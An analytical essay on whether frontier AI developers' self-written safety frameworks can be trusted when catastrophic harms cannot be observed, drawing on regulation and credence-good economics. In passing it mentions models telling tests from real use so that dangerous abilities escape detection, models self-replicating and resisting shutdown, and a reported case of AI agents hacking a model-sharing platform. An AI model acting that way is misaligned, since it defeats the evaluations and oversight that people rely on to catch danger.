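# Whether Unobservable Catastrophic Outcomes Favor or Defeat Self-Regulation of Frontier AI

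## Two pieces of regulatory advice that seem to conflict

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have written their own rules about when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and governments have to decide how far to rely on those rules. This is hard partly because regulators can't measure how well the rules work. A road safety agency can count deaths, compare this year with last, and tell whether one carmaker's vehicles do worse than another's. An agency charged with preventing AI catastrophes can't do this, because no frontier model has caused one yet, and the absence of catastrophes doesn't show whether developers have been careful or lucky. The agency has to decide whether to trust a developer's own process more, because the developer knows the model best, or less, because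 nobody can check the results.

### Developers and their safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's own written policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve developers have published one, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of every public version of these frameworks. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Their structure is much the same. In each, the developer defines capability thresholds, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, commits to testing whether its models have crossed them, and specifies what it will do if they have.

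The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) identifies two routes to catastrophe in that version. The first is misuse, in which people use a model to make weapons or mount cyberattacks. The second is autonomy, in which a model replicates itself and behaves unpredictably although nobody intended harm. Kasirzadeh treats the policy as a statistical measurement model, in which the developer infers the level of catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe, from things it can observe, such as test scores and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behavior out of a model).

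It is unclear how good an attempt these frameworks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them the most detailed voluntary risk management that organizations now use, but it describes their effectiveness as uncertain and notes that they typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power. Developers also revise the frameworks. Anthropic has published nine versions, xAI five and Google DeepMind four. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. An AI system did the first round of coding for that analysis and no second person coded independently, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A weaker commitment is also not always a worse one, since a developer may drop a test that turned out to be uninformative. Still, a company that writes its own rules can loosen them,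 and these companies often have, though the European Union and California now attach some legal duties to the frameworks.

### Three kinds of regulation, and doing without it

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulation by whether it applies to a firm's planning, its actions, or the outputs of those actions. Outputs include harms to other people as well as goods for sale.

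Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage. It prescribes particular equipment, designs or steps, as when a building code requires a smoke alarm in every bedroom. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage. It sets a result to achieve or avoid and leaves the means to the firm. For example, a factory may meet a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical with better ventilation, a different chemical or anything else that works.

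Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage. It requires firms to analyze their risks, plan against them and usually carry out the plans, but lets them choose the methods. American meat and poultry plants operate under such a rule. Each plant must review its production process step by step, identify the points where it can prevent or reduce contamination, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits and keep records that federal inspectors may read. A legislature can also require only the planning. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less, but does not require them to follow the plan.

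Self-regulation consists of rules that a firm or industry sets and enforces on itself, with no legal duty to do so. Management-based regulation is law, so a meat plant without an adequate plan violates a federal rule. A developer that abandons a purely voluntary framework faces whatever its customers, staff, partners and critics choose to do about it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of options for governing AI models in use, attributes the enforcement of AI self-regulation to reputation, contract and bilateral pressure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical. It argues that AI companies define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results, and that under the voluntary commitments no outside body can impose consequences on a company that falls short.

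The term "self-regulation" has several meanings. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) gives "enforced self-regulation" as another name for management-based regulation. Priest (1997–98), in *The Privatization of Regulation*, uses "self-regulation" for five arrangements, from voluntary codes of conduct to schemes in which the government makes the rules and an industry body runs them. An author who recommends self-regulation may therefore have inspectors and fines in mind, and does not necessarily support leaving AI developers alone.

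### The two pieces of advice

The first piece of advice, from Coglianese and Lazer, is to regulate how firms manage their risks when harmful outputs are hard to measure and firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one prescribed technology to suit them. They reach this advice largely by elimination, since performance standards require measurement and technology standards require firms to be alike. Where neither condition holds, firms know much more than the government about how their conduct leads to harm, so society can gain more from letting them choose their methods. But it gains only if the government can make firms include public goals in their plans and then carry the plans out. Otherwise, Coglianese and Lazer expect firms to neglect whatever is costly to them.

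Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this advice to AI. They argue that the outputs that worry people can be too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor, and that management-based regulation may often be the only practical option where harms are hidden. They mean binding requirements, possibly with outside audits, and they insist on continuing human oversight.

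The second piece of advice, the visibility condition, is that self-regulation works mainly where someone able to reward or punish a firm can see how it performs. People who write about regulation often assume this, but it is surprisingly hard to find a text that states it. The closest is a working paper on pollution, *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). Lenox reasons that if activists and customers have good information about how much each firm pollutes, they can put pressure on the worst firms and reward the best, which gives each firm a reason to clean up without any law. Usually they have poor information, so they put pressure on large, well-known firms, which may not be the dirtiest, and a clean firm struggles to prove that it is clean. Firms also end up sharing one reputation. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal,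 India, which killed more than 2,000 people, the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Lenox concludes that a firm's efforts to regulate itself alone are often insufficient.

"Often insufficient" is much weaker than "works only if visible". Lenox also allows that an industry could succeed collectively if its program has explicit ways to monitor members and penalize those that cheat.

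Other sources support the visibility condition less directly. According to industry case studies from the Australian Treasury (2019), information gaps affect both firms' incentive and their ability to regulate themselves well. An encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw holds that a firm's internal standards need no legal force if suppliers compete, consumers have adequate information and no costs fall on outsiders. These conditions are meant to be sufficient for self-regulation, but they may not be necessary. (An AI catastrophe would violate the last one by imposing very large costs on outsiders.) McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019), in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a review of about a hundred sources for the British government, found that reputational incentives work only where the people who matter to a firm are aware of the scheme. But people can be aware of a scheme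 without knowing how each member performs under it. Priest's list of favorable conditions includes the ability to punish noncompliance, which requires detecting it, but does not include visibility itself. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, defend self-regulation as effective and efficient in at least some contexts. The visibility condition is a reasonable generalization, but an argument that treats it as an established law of regulation claims too much.

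The two pieces of advice are compatible as stated, since Coglianese and Lazer are choosing among kinds of law, while Lenox is asking how firms behave beyond what the law requires. A government could follow both by making risk management compulsory and inspecting it. But they draw different lessons from the fact that a firm knows things about its own risks that outsiders cannot measure. Coglianese and Lazer treat this as a reason to let the firm choose its methods, while Lenox uses it to explain why a careless firm and a careful one can look alike from outside. Inspection eases this tension only if inspectors can recognize good risk management without ever seeing whether it worked.

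This also assumes that the firm has the relevant knowledge, which is more plausible for factories than for AI. An AI developer may know little more than anyone else about some catastrophes.

### Five ways an outcome can be hidden

A hidden outcome is a harm that nobody can measure in time to judge or correct the firm that may cause it. Harms can go unmeasured for several reasons, and the reason determines who remains uncertain about them.

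Some harms are so rare that neither the firm nor outsiders can learn their true rate by counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a certain model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a mass-casualty attack. The developer, rival firms, the regulator and the public would most likely see no attack for centuries. Disasters at chemical plants are similar on a smaller scale, since a badly run plant can operate for years before anything terrible happens. The firm may still know more than outsiders about the leaks and malfunctions along the way.

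Severity works differently. If a model copied itself across the internet and resisted every attempt to shut it down, or if an engineered pathogen escaped from a laboratory and started a pandemic, everyone would know, but too late. Regulators of ordinary hazards learn from accidents. After a plane crashes, investigators find the cause and the rules change. This works only if the first accident does tolerable harm and leaves society able to change its rules. Before a catastrophe, the developer may have a better idea of the odds than the regulator has, but it cannot observe the outcome either.

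Delay can hide a harm from the public and regulators but not from the company responsible. Asbestos causes cancers that appear decades after exposure, and for much of that time some manufacturers had evidence of the danger while the public knew little about it. Similarly, someone could steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use them years later to help design a weapon. In the meantime, the regulator and the public would see nothing, and rival firms probably wouldn't either, but the developer might well know about the theft. It would then have a real advantage in knowledge, but also a real temptation to keep quiet.

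A harm can also be visible when its source is not. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention linked unsafe food to about 5,000 deaths and 76 million illnesses a year, but contamination was hard to trace to a particular processing plant. Coglianese and Lazer argue that plants therefore had too little incentive to take proper care. Kasirzadeh describes an AI version in which attackers combine several models that had each seemed safe alone. The regulator, the public and rival developers would see the damage without knowing whose model had mattered. A developer that kept records of how people used its model might recognize its own part, but one that had released its model's weights for public download might not. Kasirzadeh also considers longer causal chains, such as an AI arms race that adds to international instability and ends in conflict. Company records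 could not show how much one developer had contributed to that conflict.

Finally, a harm may have no precedent. Manufacturers sold chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants and aerosol propellants for decades before the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out, in 1974, that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Until then, neither the manufacturers nor any regulator had known to look for the damage. Anthropic's first policy tried to anticipate dangers before they occurred, but it left its highest danger levels undefined. It had a provisional category that might include systems able to survive for long periods against human resistance or to automate scientific research completely. Nobody has watched such a system fail, so nobody knows which measurements would give warning. The developer can examine the model most closely, but it has no past case to compare it with.

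A catastrophe can be hidden in several of these ways at once, and they affect trust differently. A developer with early evidence of a delayed harm has the very knowledge that makes giving developers discretion attractive, but outsiders have good reason to wonder what it will do with that knowledge. When a harm has no precedent, the developer's honesty matters less, because even an honest company can be wrong about it.

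There are three positions on what to do. The first is that hidden outcomes favor leaving risk management to developers, because they understand their models best. The second is that hidden outcomes defeat self-regulation, because nobody outside a company can reward it for being careful or punish it for being negligent. The third is that the law should require risk management and inspectors should check it. Defenders of these positions disagree about how much a clean record proves, whether near misses and model tests can stand in for catastrophes, and whether outsiders can see how well a developer manages risk. They also disagree about whether developers would bear enough of the loss and what to learn from other industries with rare disasters.

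## The case that hidden outcomes favor leaving risk management to developers

People who want governments to leave catastrophic risk to AI developers rarely set out their whole argument. Much of it comes from the theory of regulation, and a strong version runs as follows:

1. A government cannot measure, in time to act, how far a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe.
2. Frontier AI varies too much, or changes too fast, for a government to prescribe safe designs.
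3. So a government that wants less risk has to rely on how well developers manage it.
4. Developers know more than anyone else about how their models could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one.
5. Developers have enough reason of their own to use this knowledge, and binding rules would make them use it less well.
6. So governments should leave the management of catastrophic risk to developers.

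Regulation scholars offer good support for relying on developers' risk management. They offer much less support for the claims about what developers know and what they will do with that knowledge, and the conclusion depends mostly on those claims.

### How measurement and variety select an instrument

Coglianese and Lazer start from the government's costs. If a government could research, write, monitor and enforce rules for free, any kind of regulation would work. It could make a list of required technologies as detailed as it liked and revise it whenever a better one appeared, or it could tax each firm for the exact social cost of the harm it causes. Real governments have limited resources, so they should choose the instrument that reaches a given goal at the lowest total cost to firms and government.

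Which instrument that is depends on how much it costs the government to measure outputs and how alike the firms are. The government can measure outputs indirectly, for instance by working out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from what goes into the process, without putting a detector on the chimney. Coglianese and Lazer call an industry homogeneous only if most of its firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays fairly stable over time.

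| | Firms alike and technology stable | Firms varied or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outputs cheap to measure** | Performance-based or technology-based regulation | Performance-based regulation |
| **Outputs costly or impossible to measure** | Technology-based regulation | Management-based regulation |

Suppose a regulator wants to protect factory workers from a toxic vapor. If the factories are nearly identical and the vapor is easy to measure, the regulator can either cap exposure or require a particular ventilation system. Coglianese and Lazer would generally expect the cap to cost less, because each factory can look for the cheapest way to meet it. If the factories differ but the vapor is easy to measure, the cap still works, but the required system will suit some factories and waste money in others. If the factories are alike and the vapor is hard to measure, the required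 system is the better choice, because equipment that protects workers in one factory will probably protect them in the rest.

When the factories differ and nobody can measure the vapor, the regulator can't check the result or name the right equipment. It can still require each factory to study its own hazards and plan against them. Coglianese and Lazer think this can do some good even where a firm's interests overlap with the public's. A duty to plan makes a firm look for cheap safety improvements, which it might otherwise not do because the search costs more than it expects to save.

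They mean planning that the law requires, so their scheme supports relying on developers to manage risk, but not leaving risk management up to them.

Catastrophes add another reason to look at management. *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese's short paper on events such as plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, points out that a disaster may not come from the failure of any single component. Parts that each meet a regulator's standard, such as one for the flammability of a building material or the reliability of a security check, can still interact badly, and firms with similar technologies combine parts in different ways. A performance standard does not help much either, because the performance that matters is whether the whole system avoids killing people, and regulators do not want to wait for deaths to find out.

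Something similar could happen with AI. A developer might give a model web access and a set of passwords, and monitor it with a system that recognizes known kinds of attack. Each part might pass its own test, and the model might still use the passwords to break into another company's computers in a way the monitoring system did not recognize. Someone has to examine how the parts work together, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

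### From factories to AI

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is both hard to measure and highly varied. Developers build AI systems for many purposes, with different network designs, data and training methods, and keep changing them. A fixed rule can therefore miss its target. For example, if a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by using zip codes that correlate with race. Coglianese and Crum would instead have firms document what a system is for and how it might fail, test it, monitor it in use and correct the problems they find. They think this approach is especially valuable for hidden harms, because it can force firms to look for a wide range of dangers and define ones that nobody has yet defined.

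Their evidence comes mostly from other fields. They cite research that found less toxic air pollution in American states with planning laws, and less foodborne illness after regulators introduced planning rules for food. These results are encouraging, but they were possible only because someone eventually measured the pollution and the illness, and nobody can run the same check on a rule against AI catastrophes.

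Much of the variety that Coglianese and Crum describe also lies outside frontier AI. They discuss self-driving cars, social media feeds, hiring software and film recommendations. The harms they examine most closely include a pedestrian's death in Arizona and a teenager's suicide in London, both of which investigators could study afterwards. A government worried about catastrophes needs rules for only a small group of companies, so it can avoid the hopeless task of writing one rulebook for all of these systems.

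The dozen or so companies with safety frameworks train broadly similar models by broadly similar methods. By contrast, when Coglianese wrote, American rules on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities under one agency and more than 70,000 under another, and he gave these numbers as a reason to involve firms in their own regulation. With so few frontier developers, an AI regulator could study each one in detail. If similarity between firms were the only consideration, frontier AI would be an industry for which a government can prescribe technology.

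But the scheme also considers change over time, and on that factor frontier AI fits the argument well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, told developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as more of the progress comes from outside the initial training run.

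But rapid change is a different problem from variety between firms. A regulator of a dozen similar developers would need one set of rules that it could revise often, rather than the thousands of different rules needed to cover 70,000 dissimilar plants. Legislatures are bad at frequent revision, but an agency with expert staff might manage it. Rapid change also makes developers' own plans go out of date. Some precautions change slowly, such as limits on who can copy a model's weights, and Coglianese and Crum accept that a few specific requirements can accompany a general duty to manage risk. Frontier AI is a poor subject for detailed design rules, but this falls well short of showing that a government can prescribe nothing.

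### What a developer knows about the risk

A developer clearly knows more than outsiders about its own process, including what data it used, which tests it ran, how people got around its safeguards and who has tried to steal its models. It is much less clear that developers know more about how likely a catastrophe is or what would prevent one.

Regulation theory mainly supports the claim that firms understand their own processes better than regulators do. Coglianese and Lazer assume "for sake of analysis" that a firm can generally find ways to reach a public goal more easily than the government can. That assumption is reasonable for a food plant, which can trace contamination to a machine and clean it. Coglianese calls firms the cheapest source of information "about their own processes and about potential control methods". In the same paper, however, he warns that firms may not take very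 unlikely events seriously enough to analyze them.

To estimate the risk that a model helps terrorists make a biological weapon, a developer needs to know who wants such a weapon, which skills they lack, whether suppliers would sell them the materials and how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak. Intelligence and public health agencies know more about some of this than any AI company does, but they may be unable to share it. In 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a tool to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons, a subject on which the government holds secrets.

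Developers are also uncertain about their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. It also reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The safeguards were prudent, but developers are supposed to be trusted because they know their own models, and these companies were unsure what theirs could do.

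A defender of the argument can reply that developers need only know more than regulators, who may know almost nothing. This is fair, since the scheme compares firms with governments and does not require either to know everything. But a smaller advantage in knowledge makes developers' discretion less valuable. It also means that developers and governments may each know relevant things the other does not, and leaving everything to developers would then waste what governments know.

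The advantage also creates a political danger. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that people submit to US agencies on AI policy, notes that earlier researchers warned of "information capture", in which companies use the volume and technical complexity of information to gain control over regulators' decisions. A regulator that cannot follow the technical argument may defer to a developer even when the developer is wrong. Coglianese and Lazer also say that firms lack the motive to reveal what they know about the effects of their conduct.

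### Shared norms in place of measurement

Organization theorists have a different answer to the problem of unmeasurable work. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) asked how managers can get employees to cooperate when the employees' goals only partly coincide. A manager can monitor what people do or what results they achieve. In a tin can factory, the manager knows which steps produce a good can, so he can just watch the workers and machines. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down what makes a good buyer, but the manager can count sales, profits and unsold dresses.

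Neither method works in a corporate research laboratory, because no set of rules can produce scientific breakthroughs and it may take fifty years to recognize a discovery's value. Ouchi argues that such laboratories rely on "clan control". They recruit people whose long training has taught them to value good science, and they reinforce those values through seminars, professional meetings and publication.

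A supporter of self-regulation could say much the same about frontier AI developers, which are also research laboratories. If nobody can measure safety or knows which steps guarantee it, perhaps the best protection is a staff that cares about it. Ouchi also warns that where people cannot measure performance reliably, a control system based on measurement tends to reward a narrow range of unhelpful behavior. For instance, an inspector who counted safety tests might get many easy tests and few informative ones.

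I'd be a mistake to carry this over directly to the relationship between governments and companies, however.

Ouchi says people can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if their goals hardly conflict, and otherwise have to monitor one another closely. A government wants fewer catastrophes, while a developer also wants customers, investors and a lead over its rivals. Clan control also needs stable membership, and Ouchi lists growth, turnover and specialization among the things that undermine it. Frontier developers have grown very quickly and hire from one another, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

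A clan can also go far wrong before anyone corrects it, which may be tolerable in an ordinary laboratory, where failure means wasted salaries. Ouchi's example of work in which a single failure would be unacceptable is the Apollo moon program, where he prefers having hundreds of ground controllers monitor every step. But AI developers cannot specify every step that makes a model safe, the way Apollo's engineers could specify every step of a flight. Ouchi does not discuss work like frontier AI, in which methods are as uncertain as in a laboratory and failure is as unacceptable as it was for Apollo.

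### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

A simpler objection to binding rules is that nobody has yet shown enough evidence to justify them. Few people who raise it want governments to do nothing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He agreed in the same message that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

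The worry about acting early is reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm.

Hidden outcomes make waiting more dangerous, because the conclusive evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Anyone who asks for evidence before regulation should therefore say what evidence, short of a disaster, would be enough. Someone who would accept a convincing laboratory demonstration or a serious near miss could still be persuaded by facts, but accepting only mass casualties as evidence means opposing prevention in practice.

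Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used calls for evidence to delay regulation. The comparison is imperfect, because scientists already had strong evidence that smoking kills, and nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. These cases show that an industry can exploit a call for evidence, but such a call may still be sincere and correct.

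Their practical proposal is more persuasive. They argue that regulation should first aim to help people identify and study AI risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would serve that aim. A government does not need proof of harm before it requires developers to report what they find, because it would get that proof from the reports. This is a good answer to people who think all binding rules are premature, but a weaker argument for rules that stop a developer from training or releasing a model.

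### What supporters of voluntary frameworks say

In public debate, supporters have emphasized innovation and international competition more than regulation theory. Vice President J. D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that requiring prior government approval would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. These arguments concern the harm regulation could do, and would apply even if regulators could measure catastrophic risk perfectly.

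The arguments made in 2026 are closer to the theory. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether models do what their developers intend), give oversight staff enough power, and accept outside evaluation and review by an independent board committee. The White House announced no means of enforcement. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

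Trump's explanation was that the models are very complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. This is the argument that developers know their models best, but it is hard to reconcile with an agreement that relies on independent audits. If outsiders cannot understand the models, the audits will achieve little, and if they can, a government could use auditors too. House Speaker Mike Johnson instead cited the speed of change, saying that technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas of an earlier House task force on AI.

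Some supporters see the agreement as incomplete. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions open. A month later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), Londono allowed for some binding law, arguing for light-touch legislation that would address core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

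Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, developers will use what they know to prevent catastrophes because it is in their interest. But Duball also relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to the report, the company ignored the concerns and its executives pressed for faster testing. If the report is accurate, OpenAI failed to act on the kind of inside knowledge that is supposed to make developers the best managers of risk.

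## The case that hidden outcomes defeat self-regulation

Critics of self-regulation argue that even a developer that knows the risks will take costly precautions for other people's sake only if somebody rewards it for doing so or punishes it for failing to. Customers can go elsewhere, rivals can retaliate, an industry association can expel the company, and a government can threaten to intervene, but only once they find out that the company has been careless. If carelessness shows only in a catastrophe that may not come for decades, they find out too late to hold the company to its own rules.

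Lenox expects purely altruistic self-regulation to be rare in any industry, because a firm that pays for precautions nobody rewards has higher costs than its rivals, and shareholders tend to remove managers who put the public ahead of profit. The argument therefore doesn't depend on AI executives being unusually greedy.

### Who could punish a careless developer

Customers exert the weakest of these pressures. A company that buys access to an AI model can tell whether the model writes working code and how much it costs, but not whether the developer's safeguards would stop a skilled terrorist, so it can't pay extra for safeguards that would. Publishing more information may not help. Lenox warns that a firm that releases detailed figures about itself may only attract more criticism, because nobody has comparable figures for its rivals. A developer that reports an alarming test result runs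 the same risk.

Pressure from customers would still be weak if every model carried an accurate label stating its chance of causing a catastrophe. Nearly all the victims would be other people, so a customer would have little selfish reason to pay to reduce the risk.

Rivals can see more because they know when a developer releases a model, can test the released version, and hire one another's engineers. They might notice if a developer skipped months of testing. But they also need a way to punish it. Lenox mentions lobster-fishing communities in New England where people cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfishes. AI companies can't lawfully sabotage one another, and antitrust law restricts collective boycotts. Their easiest response to a rival that skips its tests is to skip their own, which makes the problem worse.

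An association could expel a member that cheats instead. Some developers already coordinate on safety through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). Expulsion would hurt only if customers or governments treated members better than outsiders, and they have little reason to do so if they can't tell whether members are safer. Associations also depend on their members' support, and a firm that expects punishment can leave first.

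Hidden outcomes weaken a government's threat to step in least, because a government can act on suspicion, public alarm or a leaked document without measuring the risk. Economists have modeled when such a threat works. *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) starts from a model by Peter DeMarzo and co-authors in which brokers invest their customers' money and can lie about the returns. A body that the brokers own investigates some of those who report poor returns. The government can investigate too, but at a higher cost. Without the threat of government investigation, the body investigates very little, because customers who can't rely on investigations have to offer brokers a larger share of the profits to keep them honest. But if the government sets its own standards after seeing the body's, the body adopts strict standards to keep the government out.

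Van Koten changes one assumption, so that the government hears what the body promises but learns only afterwards how rigorously it investigated. The body then gains by promising more rigorous investigations than it carries out. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior, the body does no investigating and leaves it all to the government. Laboratory experiments in which people made these decisions supported the model.

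A safety framework is a promise of this kind. A government can read it without learning whether the developer ran the tests properly or overruled the people who ran them. The result could also be worse than in Van Koten's model, where the government can investigate for itself. If the developer is lax and no agency has the staff to examine a frontier model, nobody examines it properly. Van Koten proposes a fairly modest remedy, in which the government checks that the body does what it announced and penalizes it if it doesn't.

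### Credence goods and the incentive to conceal

Economists call something a "credence good" if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. A patient who recovers from an operation may never learn whether it was necessary. Protection against AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because the public can't judge its quality and doesn't choose the supplier.

Núñez Errázuriz (2000), in *A Repeated Game of Self Regulation*, notes that self-regulation is common in these markets, including medicine and finance. It may have survived there because it works, but Núñez Errázuriz warns that its record is very hard to assess, because a lack of exposed fraud could mean either that there was none or that nobody exposed it.

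The paper models a self-regulatory body whose members may defraud consumers. The body can be an association of firms or a single firm that monitors its own staff, so the model can describe an AI developer with an internal safety team. In each period the body chooses how vigilant to be and, if it discovers a fraud, whether to tell the public. Consumers never see how vigilant the body was, only whether a fraud has come to light, and if one has, they take their business elsewhere. The central result is that the body always does better to hide any fraud it finds.

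An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a body earns $10 million a year while the public trusts it, and $4 million a year once the public learns of a failure. It values income a year from now at 90% of the same income today. Its inspectors find a serious failure that nobody else knows of. If the body exposes the failure, it loses $6 million every year from next year on, which is worth $54 million today. If it conceals the failure and there is a 10% chance of a leak, its expected loss is $5.4 million. This ignores further failures in later years, which would shrink both losses without changing which is larger. Concealment has the smaller expected loss unless a leak is certain, because a leak would cost the body no more than exposing the failure itself.

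This assumes that consumers punish a confession as harshly as a cover-up, which can reasonably be doubted because people are often angrier about the cover-up. But the most the public can take from this body is all of its future income, which is worth $90 million. Even if a leaked cover-up destroyed the body, confessing would be the better financial choice only if the chance of a leak were above 60%.

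The model also shows how much a body will spend on being careful in the first place. Let H and L be its yearly income with and without the public's trust, δ the weight it gives to next year's income, and γ the chance that a failure it has found leaks out. Let p(careless) and p(careful) be the chances that it finds a failure in a given year under each policy. Being careful pays only if its extra yearly cost is less than

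(H − L) × δγ × [p(careless) − p(careful)] / [1 − δ + δγ × p(careless)]

Suppose the body in the example would find a failure in 50% of years if it were careless and in 10% if it were careful, because its care would deter most failures. The table shows how much it would be willing to pay for that care.

| What the public can observe | Most the body would pay for care each year |
|---|---|
| Whether the body is careful | $5.4 million |
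| One in ten of the failures it finds | $1.5 million |
| One in a hundred of the failures it finds | $0.2 million |
| Only a catastrophe, with a yearly chance of one in a thousand if the body is careless and zero if it is careful | $0.05 million |

The bottom row applies the formula to the kind of harm people fear from AI. The formula counts only lost income, leaving out lawsuits, conscience and the chance that the catastrophe kills the managers too. Still, a company that responded only to its reputation would spend about a hundredth as much on preventing a hidden catastrophe as it would if the public could see how careful it was.

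Two of the model's other results are uncomfortable for AI developers. First, vigilance is worthwhile for a self-regulating body only if it prevents more failures than it uncovers. A body that gets much better at finding problems but not at preventing them has more embarrassing information that might leak, so it does best by not looking. A developer with excellent tests for dangerous abilities could be in this position because it will find more of them. Second, low vigilance is always one of the stable outcomes, even when high vigilance could be worthwhile. If consumers expect the body to be careless, they pay it accordingly, and it gains nothing by taking care that they can't see.

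Núñez Errázuriz doesn't conclude that governments should abolish self-regulation. A self-regulatory body would itself benefit if it could make concealment impossible, for example by opening its books to outsiders, because consumers would then have a reason to trust it. A public regulator working alongside the body can make failures more likely to come to light, which gives the body a stronger motive to prevent them.

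Later work also suggests that a self-regulatory body can sometimes gain by exposing fraud. In *Can self regulation work?*, the same economist, publishing as Núñez (2007), allows for consumers who are unsure what type of body they are dealing with. Exposing a fraud can then improve the body's reputation, if consumers take it as a sign of vigilance. This gives the guilty member a reason to bribe the body to keep quiet, but even a bribed body produces more vigilance and less fraud than no self-regulation. *Experimental evidence of the reputational incentives of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (Lima and Núñez, 2015) found that disclosure could be an equilibrium under some conditions. Participants generally behaved as the theory predicts when they knew how likely a vigilant body and a lax one each were to detect fraud, but the public has no such figures for AI developers.

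These models fit some AI dangers better than others. They describe a body that recognizes a failure when it finds one, as a developer would if it discovered that someone had stolen a model's weights. Removing the temptation to conceal would achieve very little if a developer honestly misread an ambiguous test result, which the models don't cover.

### Government advice on when to use self-regulation

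Some governments have set criteria for when self-regulation is suitable, and frontier AI meets them poorly. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* reports a federal handbook's advice that self-regulation may be feasible if a problem doesn't seriously threaten people's health or safety, carries little risk, would do little damage, and is one the market can fix. The handbook says officials should consider direct regulation when a problem is high-risk or high-impact. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI might be unlikely in any one year, but its impact would be high.

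The Commission also lists conditions that favor co-regulation, in which industry shares the work with government. They include a few firms that cover most of the industry, similar products, a common interest in making the scheme work, and few barriers to entry. Frontier AI has few firms and fairly similar products, but entering the market is very expensive.

A later version of the Australian guidance, from the Office of Impact Analysis (2023), recommended self-regulation where breaking the rules would pose little risk to the community. It considered self-regulation unviable if an industry has no incentive to follow its own rules, and warned that perceived conflicts of interest could threaten safety in fields such as aviation and healthcare. The main documents no longer include this advice. The *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework* (2026), which took effect in July, requires officials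 to consider at least one non-regulatory option unless they can show that none is viable, but neither it nor the accompanying *Practical Guide for Agencies* (2026) has a test for when self-regulation is suitable. It would therefore be wrong to cite the older advice as current Australian policy, though its removal does not weaken its reasoning.

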